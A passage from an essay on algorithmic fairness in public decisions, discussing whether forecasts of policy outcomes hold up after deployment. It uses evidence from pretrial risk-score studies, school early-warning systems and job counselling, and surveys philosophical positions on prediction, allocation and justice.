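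The size of a gap also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) uses shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees are more likely than others to be in families. If the city had housing for 5% of the people in shelters and put families first, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others would get it. The difference is about one percentage point, but refugees would have a 26% better chance of getting housing. Giving families 70% of the housing and single adults 30% would cut that relative advantage to 13%. A single adult waiting for a room might object to a one-point gap that an official considers negligible.

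### Repairing the algorithm or the institution

Narayanan would say that most of this effort is misdirected. An employer who doesn't know how to choose good staff buys software to hide the problem, and researchers then make the software fair. He calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage". His criticism could also apply to a job centre that refines its score when its courses don't help anyone. Narayanan admits, though, that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

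Forecasting outcomes can answer part of this objection, because the new policy need not include an algorithm. In Zezulka and Genin's formula, the decision rule can be a lottery, a caseworker's usual practice or a course for everyone, as the table of places showed. Raji and colleagues likewise urge organisations to consider universal provision, larger budgets or better services as well as targeting. Narayanan himself favours comparing the value of accuracy with that of wider access.

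Some comparisons may count against using predictions at all. Narayanan describes a study in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Their answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. The researchers concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people that dangerous. An audit comparing two versions of a bail score would not have raised the possibility of releasing everyone the score flags.

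But the agency still chooses which alternatives to forecast, and it may leave out the ones it doesn't want to pay for. Its records are also least informative about the deepest reforms, because they contain no outcomes for help it has never offered, such as wage subsidies or childcare. To forecast the effects of that help, the agency would need evidence from other places or a trial of its own. If it compares only the policies its records cover, the forecast will favour institutions much like the present one.

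## Do forecasts hold up after deployment?

An agency can forecast a new policy's effects carefully and still be wrong. If most such forecasts fail, officials might do better to stick to fairness tests on past data, which at least measure something definite. The best evidence on this objection comes from American courts, where researchers have both simulated what risk scores could achieve and measured what happened when judges received them.

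### The bail simulation

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City records to simulate letting a machine-learning model make these decisions instead. The paper projected that the model could cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did. Alternatively, the model could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

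The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

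Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, trace the projected gains to flaws in the judges' decisions. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, and often released high-risk people whose latest offence was minor. Even a model that imitated the judges reduced crime more than they did, which suggests that the judges treated similar cases inconsistently.

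These forecasts assume that the computer decides. Courts that use risk scores normally leave the decision to a judge, who may ignore the score, so an analyst also has to predict how judges will use it.

### Kentucky's judges

In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the change in 2018, using records of more than a million cases. Judges set bail differently, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

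Judges in rural, mostly white areas relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, so statewide, white defendants gained more from the new bail practices. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. A forecast that assumed the same response across the state would have missed these regional differences, even if it got the average right.

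Kentucky's judges received a recommendation along with the risk score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that a recommendation to be lenient made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases (the 2024 version estimated 50%). One explanation is that judges who follow official advice get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. But judges followed the advice unevenly, which widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, so no test of the scores could have detected it.

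Kentucky used a different tool from the New York model, and only as advice. Its disappointing results therefore don't refute the New York simulation, which might still be accurate for a court that followed the model automatically. But a legislature that expected the simulated gains from an advisory score would have been relying on a forecast for a different policy.

### One risk score in Wisconsin and Utah

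*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County trial in Wisconsin, which measured judges' responses more directly. Court staff calculated a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every case, using the defendant's age and criminal history. If the case number was even, the judge received the scores and a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. Otherwise the judge received neither.

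*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. The table shows how often judges refused to release defendants on a promise alone, and how often they would have refused if they had always followed the recommendation.

| | Judges without the PSA | Judges with the PSA | If judges always followed the PSA |
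|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County (interim data, 1,891 cases) | 25% | 26% | 36% |
| Utah (9,855 cases) | 82% | 76% | about 35% |

An analyst who assumed that judges would follow the recommendations would have forecast an 11-point rise in Dane County and a fall of more than 45 points in Utah. The actual changes were less than one point in Dane County and about five points in Utah. The forecasts would have been wrong in opposite directions because judges were more lenient than the tool in Dane County and much harsher in Utah. The same scores can also lead to different recommendations, because each area has its own rules for converting them.

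The average change in Dane County was small, but it was larger for some defendants. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 with two years of follow-up. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, court officials released 45% on a promise when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Even so, the PSA had no detectable effect on new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. New crime occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without.

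Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations but are sure of neither. The scores may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants very well in Dane County. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court if released on a promise but not if they had to pay bail. The rest would behave the same in either case.

Under the second explanation, if officials moved 13% of a group from release on a promise to cash bail, and 5% of those people responded, misconduct in the group would fall by less than one percentage point. Someone who knew both numbers in advance could have predicted the null result, but the county had to run the trial to get them.

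### Did the scores widen gaps by gender or race?

In their interim analysis of Dane County, Imai and colleagues found suggestive signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. Without the PSA, the judge released 79% of women and 74% of men on a promise. With it, the judge released 84% of women and 72% of men, so the gap grew from about 5 points to 12.

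But only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women. By a simple calculation, the 6.5-point change has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. For race, the PSA had little effect on the judge's decisions. The final summary also reports no effect on racial fairness, and gives no separate results for women and men. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, later analyses of the judge's errors found no significant effect of the PSA for either gender or any race.

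The PSA does not use gender or race as an input. If the gender gap did grow, the judge's use of the scores must have been part of the cause, since the judge became more lenient with women whatever their risk. A forecast based only on the scoring formula would have missed this.

### A simulation and a measurement of the same score

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to decide which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the actual effect of using the score, then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

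Young people have higher risk scores because they reoffend more often. If judges had always followed the scores, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences would have been 53% longer. The measured increases were 4 points and 12%. Judges often spared young defendants despite their scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency.

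A forecast that assumed partial compliance by judges would have been only somewhat more accurate. Fewer than half of the people whom the score recommended for diversion avoided jail or prison. If an analyst had halved the simulated effect to account for this, the forecast for young defendants would have been 7.5 points, still almost twice the measured figure. To get closer, the analyst would also have needed to know that judges made exceptions mainly for young defendants.

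Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulation, following the score would have reduced incarceration and shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. In practice, the score had no net effect on incarceration for nonviolent offenders, and in the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety. Racial disparities didn't change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Judges there were more likely to be lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores.

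Stevenson and Doleac ran the simulation after the fact, as a benchmark. The comparison shows, for one score in one state, how large an error the assumption of full compliance can produce. It doesn't test a forecast that Virginia relied on, because nobody had predicted that judges would always follow the score.

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, and their sentences unexpectedly became shorter on average. The new guidelines allowed longer sentences for people with high scores and made no provision for shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically if they were lenient and the person reoffended. They say that such outcomes "would be hard to predict with policy simulations".

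Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an out-of-state address did little to predict risk. A forecaster therefore needs to know why officials depart from a score as well as how often.

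The evidence on courts is also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that combined 22 observational studies and found modest reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomised trial in Dane County found neither benefit.

### Accurate predictions and unchanged lives

A forecast can also fail because the help that follows a prediction does little good. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that estimates each pupil's risk of not graduating. In a 2025 study, Perdomo and colleagues found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

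A risk score only identifies a pupil, and the school then has to help. One school might provide a tutor while another phones the parents, so "flagged" doesn't describe a single treatment, which makes the consistency assumption harder to defend.

The problem may be common in education. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar system at an Ontario college. In *Fairness Theatre*, they say there is limited evidence that the help these systems trigger reduces dropout. They also note another finding by Perdomo and colleagues, that models based on pupils' communities predicted as well as those based on individual pupils. If risk depends mostly on which school a pupil attends, the state may do more by helping whole schools.

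Wisconsin's schools show why a system's accuracy shouldn't be treated as a forecast of its effects. Zezulka and Genin's formula would have required an estimate of how often similar pupils graduated with and without each kind of help. If the data had shown that the help had little effect, the formula would have correctly forecast little improvement.

The French experiment with job counselling, described earlier, is a harder case for the formula because the counselling did help the people who received it, though partly at other job seekers' expense. Suppose an agency offers counselling to half its job seekers. From the 2.5-point difference within a single area, it would forecast an average gain of

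$$0.5\times2.5=1.25\text{ points}$$

But displacement would cost the other half 2.1 points, so the people offered counselling would gain only 0.4 points compared with areas that had none. Taking these estimates at face value, the average effect is

$$0.5\times0.4-0.5\times2.1=-0.85\text{ points}$$

The estimates are too uncertain to show that counselling did overall harm, but they don't support the forecast of a gain either. The forecast assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on decisions about other people, which is false here. In the version of the study published in 2013, Crépon and colleagues add that the gains were temporary and that displacement was worse in weak labour markets. An agency that measured the effect of counselling during a boom could therefore be too optimistic about its effect in a recession, especially on job seekers it didn't counsel. If most of those left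 out belonged to one group, the programme could widen a gap between groups even if everyone it counselled benefited.

### Comparing policies when the levels are unknown

Fairness decisions usually require a comparison, which can be sound even if the forecasts behind it are unsound. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for randomised trials and applies it to Dane County's interim data.

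Let $D=1$ mean that the judge demands cash bail, and let $Y^0=1$ mean that the defendant would be arrested again if released on a promise. The judge makes an error by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble, or by not demanding it from someone who wouldn't. The error rate is

$$P(D=1,Y^0=0)+P(D=0,Y^0=1)$$

A judge can err by demanding cash bail from a defendant who would not have been arrested again without it, or by releasing a defendant without cash bail who is then arrested again. The records show only the second kind of error, because nobody knows what defendants who had to pay bail would have done otherwise. In the 943 cases decided without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk score, the judge demanded cash from 238 defendants. The error rate in those cases was 22% if all 238 would have been arrested again without bail, and 48% if none would have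 been.

But the hidden part can be rewritten as

$$P(D=1,Y^0=0)=P(Y^0=0)-P(D=0,Y^0=0)$$

Because the trial assigned cases at random, $P(Y^0=0)$ is the same with and without the PSA, apart from chance. It cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. What remains uses only defendants released on a promise, whose behaviour is on record. With the PSA, 202 of 948 defendants were released this way and arrested again, and 503 were released and not arrested. Without it, the figures were 211 and 494 of 943. The change in the error rate is therefore

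$$\frac{202-503}{948}-\frac{211-494}{943}\approx-1.7\text{ points}$$

The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the data show no clear improvement. They are still far more informative about the difference between the two systems than about the error rate of either. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the PSA automatically would have produced more errors than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it.

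Forecast errors can cancel in the same way, as in the earlier example of a recession. Errors about how people will use a score don't cancel, because they affect only the policy that uses the score. In Virginia, the simulated gap between young and old defendants was nearly four times too large, even though it was a comparison.

### Publishing a range

An agency that doesn't know how its staff will respond could publish forecasts for several possible responses. In Virginia, the forecasts for young defendants would have ranged from 0 points with no response to 15 points with full compliance, and the actual figure was 4. Officials would have learned that the score was likely to disadvantage young people, and could have decided whether that was acceptable without knowing the exact amount. The results in Dane County and Utah also fell within the equivalent ranges.

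A range of forecasts is only as good as the list of possible responses used to produce it. For Virginia's sex offenders, the range would have run from no change to longer sentences, but sentences got shorter. The state might have learned from interviewing judges that a low score would make it safer for them to be lenient. It is less likely that anyone could have predicted the size of this effect.

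Ranges can also make officials too cautious. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their worst-case method to Dane County's overall recommendation on cash bail, the data were too noisy to support any change, so the method kept the existing rule. This protects people from a risky reform, but it also leaves the existing rule in place by default, even if that rule is harming people. For an agency that wants to correct an existing inequality, a wide range may be a better reason to collect more data than to do nothing.

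### Introducing a policy in stages

The most direct way to correct a forecast is to introduce the policy in some places first. A job centre network could use a new risk score in half its offices, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. If it plans to adopt the score everywhere, it can draw lots to decide which offices start first.

Some errors would show up quickly. Long-term unemployment takes a year to measure, but the network would know within weeks who was getting training places. If half the caseworkers were ignoring the score, the network could put their actual decisions into the formula and revise its forecast well before outcomes were available. It could also ask the caseworkers for their reasons.

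A trial's design has to suit the likely error. Assigning cases at random, as Dane County did, shows how a score changes decisions about individuals. But a judge who sees scores in half the cases may start to reason the same way in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Assigning whole courts or offices at random avoids this problem but requires many of them. To detect displacement, an agency has to help a larger share of people in some areas than in others, as the French researchers did.

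Fairness effects are also harder to measure than average effects. If half of job seekers are women and about 42% of all job seekers become long-term unemployed, a trial would need about 76,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the overall rate. Detecting a one-point change in the gender gap would take about 300,000, because the gap is a difference between two groups, each with half as many people. Many of the differences between policies in the Swiss forecasts were smaller than one point. A trial in one city could show that the forecast for a policy was badly wrong, but it couldn't confirm differences that small.

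Agencies also have to wait to learn whether a forecast held up. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final results arrived in January 2024. They showed no harm, but if the tool had been widening racial disparities, the county would have used it for every eligible defendant for four years before finding out. An evaluation can also end too early. In Kentucky, one that ended soon after the law took effect would have recorded the change in judges' decisions but missed their return to old habits.

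## Is fairness a matter of outcomes at all?

Trials and staged introductions can reduce forecasting errors, but some critics would object to prospective fairness even if every forecast came true. They think fairness concerns how an organisation judges people, or what it owes each of them. They also think an organisation may not be responsible for a gap in employment or credit that it did not create.

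### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the usual fairness criteria on an example with no social history. Everyone is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

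Hedden considers this algorithm perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and nobody could predict the coins better. In his example, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| Predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those who got tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
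| Predicted tails, among those who got heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Got heads, among those predicted heads | 75% | 60% |

Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists, only calibration holds. Statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all fail. The impossibility theorems can't explain these failures, because the two rooms have equal base rates. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50 and therefore harder to predict.

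Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require any of the other ten criteria, although breaking them may be evidence of a problem. His separate argument for calibration is that if the same score meant a different chance in each group, anyone using it would have to interpret it according to the person's group. He doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and the bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood shows why.

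Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean treating individuals worse because of the group they belong to. An algorithm that is fair in this sense can still have bad effects because of how officials use it or because society is already unjust. He compares such an algorithm to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of income from poor drivers than from rich ones. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, instead of expecting one policy to solve both problems.

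This argument conflicts less with prospective fairness than it first appears to. To compensate poor drivers, the city would have to estimate how much the charge would cost them. Hedden also accepts that separate remedies are sometimes impossible. A job centre, for instance, can't change income tax. He thinks that in some such cases there is good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is itself fair, depending partly on how people would use it. He leaves open whether the harmful effects should be called unfair.

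### Justice in prediction

Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), object that Hedden's example leaves out the conditions that make real algorithms unjust. No one gains or loses anything from the coin flips, and nobody has oppressed the people in room B. They think the game would start to seem less fair if it were repeated with real benefits and burdens.

They propose that a model is unjust if its developers could improve its performance for a systematically disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss for advantaged groups. How serious the injustice is depends on how avoidable the poor performance is, what caused it and how powerful the organisation behind the model is. One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works less well for people with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) points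 out that giving a minority more weight in the training data can make a model more accurate for that minority without making it less accurate for anyone else.

Lazar and Stone want to judge predictions separately from their consequences. An official who refuses someone a loan may cite a prediction as justification. If the developers chose that prediction because of the decisions it would lead to, the justification is circular. Developers who adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society may also bypass the democratic process. Lazar and Stone agree that outcomes and procedures matter more than predictions, but they want people with the proper authority to make decisions about both.

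Zezulka and Genin share this worry, as their story about the modellers in Graz shows. But prospective fairness doesn't require anyone to distort a prediction. An agency can ask for the most accurate estimates available and then compare the forecast results of several decision rules. The reasoning becomes circular only if someone alters the estimates to favour a rule.

Predictive justice may not cover every case either. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms used in policing. Both track crime patterns, place unequal burdens on groups, and operate in an unjust society, yet they seem morally different. The paper argues that no current theory, including theories of predictive justice, fully explains the difference.

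### Separating predictions from allocations

Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that these disputes persist because researchers want one criterion to answer two questions. The first is whether predictions contain systematic errors about a group, and the second is whether decisions distribute a good according to the right principle. That principle may differ from one good to another. Kuppler and colleagues (2021) also separate the two questions in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) goes further and argues that only the use of a prediction model can be unfair, not the model itself.

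Beigang gives the example of a university that uses school grades to predict which applicants will succeed. Four of the eight applicants have dyslexia. The model gives a high score to everyone who would succeed and a low score to everyone else, so it satisfies equalised odds. But the university admits two applicants without dyslexia and only one with it. If dyslexia should not affect someone's chance of admission, the decision rule is at fault, and a more accurate model would not help. Beigang suggests the university could use a different cut-off for applicants with dyslexia.

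Beigang also uses the distinction to answer a common objection to statistical parity. If groups repay loans at different rates, even a model that predicted repayment perfectly would violate parity. In Beigang's view, parity is not a sensible standard for predictions, though it may be the right rule for distributing some goods.

A fair distribution of places doesn't guarantee a fair distribution of success. In Beigang's figures, none of the other applicants with dyslexia would succeed. A lower cut-off could admit two applicants from each group, but both of those without dyslexia would succeed and only one of those with it. To improve on that, the university might have to provide more support as well as more places. It would therefore need to forecast what happens to students after admission, which neither of Beigang's two questions covers.

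### Can a good total justify wronging someone?

Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes matter morally. A forecast of outcomes can therefore look like a commitment to consequentialism. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write one version of the view as a search for the best policy:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,v(s_{t+1})\right]$$

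Here $\Pi$ is the set of available policies, $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $v$ is the value of that state. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only immediate results count, and at 1 the distant future counts as much as the present.

Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues reasoned similarly about bail in a 2017 paper that Beigang discusses. They treated preventing violent crime as a benefit and detention as a cost, and looked for the release rule with the highest expected net benefit. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data, they found that requiring statistical parity between racial groups lowered the net benefit. It would have led to more violent crime by released defendants and to the detention of more people who would not have committed a violent crime.

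Ignoring group membership can also do harm. Common diabetes calculators that leave out race underestimate the risk for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and overestimate it for white patients. A consequentialist would judge a rule against using race by effects like these.

Critics of consequentialism reply that a policy can improve overall outcomes by treating people in ways that are never acceptable. Suppose each of 100 defendants has a 30% chance of committing a violent crime. Detaining them all would prevent about 30 crimes, but would also jail about 70 people who would have harmed nobody. If a crime is four times as bad as a detention, the crimes prevented outweigh the detentions by 120 to 100. Someone who thinks the state may not jail people for crimes they haven't committed would still object, even if the policy affected every racial group equally. Narayanan points out that this debate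 about detention is separate from the one about racial disparities.

He gives a similar example from medicine. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, vaccinating the most socially active people first would, according to one study, have saved far more lives than starting with the oldest. That does not settle who should have gone first, because society may have a duty to protect its frailest members.

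A good result for a group can also disadvantage some of its members. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, describe an experiment with real computer science admissions data. The researchers used methods designed to admit women and men at equal rates without giving the model anyone's gender. The resulting models relied heavily on each applicant's subfield and favoured subfields with more women, which disadvantaged women applying to male-dominated subfields.

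These are good reasons not to judge a policy by its total benefit alone, but they don't count against forecasting. In Card and Smith's formula, a forecast supplies only the probabilities of different future states. People still have to choose the values, the discount factor and which policies to consider. Card and Smith describe moral prohibitions as constraints on $\Pi$. A court could, for example, rule out policies that detain anyone below a certain level of risk, then compare the forecasts for the remaining policies.

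The value $v$ doesn't have to be a total either. Card and Smith note that a sum cannot distinguish an equal society from an unequal one with the same total well-being. Zezulka and Genin's measure $\varphi$ can measure that difference. Card and Smith also argue that many standard fairness tests are a narrow kind of consequentialism. They count only the people the algorithm assesses, give no weight to later effects, and use a single statistic as the only measure of value.

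Still, a forecast of group outcomes will miss some wrongs. Suppose caseworkers gave training places to their friends. If those friends resembled other clients and benefited as much from training, the forecast would be the same as for a lottery. To detect the favouritism, the agency would have to check how caseworkers chose people.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that algorithms on their own cannot meet a necessary condition of procedural justice in a structurally unjust society. Narayanan stresses explanations and the right to appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on the basis of flawed data and with no chance to appeal. A scandal over one such system led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. Equal error rates would not have given wrongly accused people a way to appeal.

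### Not worsening a gap and closing it

In 2016, reporters found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects that the company's data reflected segregation and differences in income. He calls the result unjust but asks how far Amazon should have to make up for centuries of injustice.

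An organisation could have a duty not to adopt policies that widen a gap, or a duty to reduce the gap, whoever caused it. Someone can accept the first duty without accepting the second, since many people think it is worse to cause an injustice than to fail to remedy one.

An organisation has to forecast the effects of its decisions whether it has a duty to correct inequality or only a duty not to increase it. A bank that denies any responsibility for historical inequality still has to estimate whether its new lending rule will make that inequality worse. Prospective fairness therefore doesn't assume that every organisation must correct society's injustices.

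Who has the duty to close a gap depends partly on the institution. Hedden suggests that public bodies may have stricter obligations than private ones. An employment service exists to help people find work, so it can't easily dismiss a gap in unemployment as someone else's problem. Lazar and Stone think that going along with injustice matters more when an organisation has more power. This might count against Amazon but not a small shop that delivers only to nearby streets.

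The duty not to worsen a gap also depends on the starting point. Amazon's service may not have made Black residents worse off than before, but it created a gap in access by helping white residents more. The job centre with places for people with long career gaps could reserve equal shares of its training for women and men. The gender gap would then be wider than under its existing lottery but the same as with no training. Whether the quota worsens the gap therefore depends on which of these the centre compares it with. Zezulka and Genin compare a policy with the present situation, which is practical, but an organisation can't assume that the present situation is fair.

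### Who chooses what to forecast?

Before forecasting, someone has to decide which outcomes matter, which groups to compare and how far ahead to look. A job centre that counts only long-term unemployment will treat a badly paid temporary job as a success. The Swiss simulation showed that policies designed around gender could widen the larger gap between citizens and foreigners. The time horizon matters too, because a long training course keeps people out of work at first even if it helps them later.

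Card and Smith conclude that choosing a measure of value is always political. Heidari, Loi and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018), reach a similar conclusion about retrospective tests. They show that statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive value parity each rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. They think computer scientists lack the expertise to decide what people should be accountable for, and should involve both the people affected and specialists in the field.

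Narayanan argues that such decisions belong in democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections. He thinks scholars should try to change public opinion instead of expecting decision-makers to adopt their preferred definition of fairness. A criterion that the public does not accept will meet fierce resistance, however well philosophers defend it. He notes that redistribution is broadly unpopular in the United States, and that many fairness measures look like affirmative action under a technical name.

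He also draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract. Lindblom thought they discover what they want only by comparing specific policies. This supports giving the public forecasts for several policies, because people who can't say how much they value equality between women and men may still be able to choose between two forecasts.

But political decisions can neglect people with little political power. Foreigners had the highest long-term unemployment in the Swiss records, yet they cannot vote in national elections there. Card and Smith raise a similar concern about future generations, who can't speak for themselves. If a majority chooses which groups to measure, it may leave out the people with the most reason to complain. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing forecasts for groups that nobody in power has asked about.

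### The path as well as the end

According to Fazelpour and colleagues, the political theorist Jon Elster would give up on designing policies around outcomes because he thinks social systems are too complicated for anyone to verify in advance that a policy will produce the desired result. People who favour a policy for other reasons can also search for a causal model that supports it. Elster would instead remove known sources of bad decisions, such as prejudice, from the procedure and then accept most of the results.

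Fazelpour and colleagues see merit in this view but think it goes too far. Elster admits that a good procedure can produce results that someone should overrule, and knowing when to overrule them requires looking at outcomes. His idea of a good procedure also depends on some view of what a good decision would be. Fazelpour and colleagues propose judging the whole path that a policy takes over time.

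Fairness depends partly on timing. One policy may quickly produce a moderately good result, while another may take much longer to produce a better one. People who suffer in the meantime may have a justified complaint even if later generations benefit. Adding up the benefits and harms year by year is not enough to decide which policy is fairer, partly because an agency can learn from early results and change course. The chance to learn may justify running a trial even though it delays help for some people.

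The path also includes what happens after a policy ends. Fazelpour and colleagues cite a labour-market model by Hu and Chen in which a temporary policy that takes account of group membership leads to lasting equality, which employers can maintain without considering group membership. A test limited to the first year would detect the unequal treatment but not its later effects.

Fazelpour and colleagues also prefer policies that work under many conditions, even if a more fragile policy could do better. In one simulation, only some employers adopted a hiring rule based on statistical parity, and applicants chose where to apply according to their chances of being hired. The benefit of one version of the rule fell quickly as fewer employers complied. Another version kept more of its benefit but segregated the workforce, because disadvantaged applicants went to the employers who complied and advantaged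 applicants went elsewhere.

Fazelpour and colleagues raise a harder moral question about how to respond to other people's predictable bad behaviour. An algorithm that accurately predicts success in a job serving racist customers may rank a well-qualified minority applicant below someone less qualified. A job centre could face the same problem if training helped men more because employers discriminated against women. Giving the training places to men might get the most people into work, but the centre would be going along with the discrimination. It needs to know how they will behave, but it can still refuse to choose trainees according to employers' prejudice.

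Building a forecasting model also involves moral choices. A forecast that treats employers' behaviour as fixed will never show the benefit of changing it. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend including people with different aims and experiences, who may notice policies or effects that others would leave out.

### Equal shares or places by need?

The job centre example tests these positions. The centre can train 20% of its clients, and more of the women than of the men have long career gaps. It could allocate places by need, drawing lots among everyone with a long career gap, or it could reserve equal shares for women and men. The table adds a third rule, which sets the shares so that the forecast gender gap disappears. Under all three rules, the centre trains only people with long career gaps, and total unemployment is the same.

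| | By need | Equal shares | Closing the gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who get a place | 24% | 20% | 35% |
| Men who get a place | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a place for a woman with a long gap | 40% | 33% | 58% |
| Chance of a place for a man with a long gap | 40% | 50% | 13% |
| Forecast gender gap | 4.4 points | 6.0 points | 0 points |

The predictions are the same under every rule, and a long gap means the same risk for women and men, so calibration can't decide between the rules. Hedden's definition of unfairness supports giving places by need, since the other two rules give some people a worse chance because of their sex. But he accepts that officials may sometimes use different cut-offs for different groups to correct a wider injustice. Lazar and Stone would not object to the predictions and would leave the choice of rule to officials with the authority to make it.

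For Beigang, the answer depends on which principle should govern training. If places must go to people in need and the overall share must not depend on sex, a policy of equal shares meets both requirements. If sex must not matter among people with the same need, the centre should allocate places by need. The two principles conflict whenever one sex has more need than the other.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) that parity isn't always required, even when the difference between groups is unjust. A supporter of equal shares might argue that women have longer career gaps because society unjustly expects them to do more caring. Even so, parity would make the injustice worse here, because women would lose training places they need.

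A consequentialist who cared only about total unemployment would be indifferent between the three rules. One who also valued equality between the sexes would prefer to close the gap. The duty not to worsen the gap permits allocating places by need, whether the centre compares that rule with its present lottery or with no training. It permits equal shares only if the centre compares them with no training.

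A strict duty to close the gap favours the third rule, but a man with a long gap would have only about a fifth of the chance of a woman in the same position. Many people would consider that unfair to him, and the law might forbid it. Allocating places by need would reduce the gap while treating equally needy people alike, so it is the most defensible rule unless the public decides that closing the gap quickly justifies disadvantaging those men. Narayanan would want the public to make that decision.

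If training eventually reduced the share of women with long gaps to 55%, as in the earlier example, the rule based on need would automatically move some places from women to men. If the centre kept the fixed shares of 35% and 5%, women's long-term unemployment would fall 1.5 points below men's. A centre that chose fixed shares would have to review them regularly to avoid creating a new gap in the opposite direction.

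## Could the law require a forecast?

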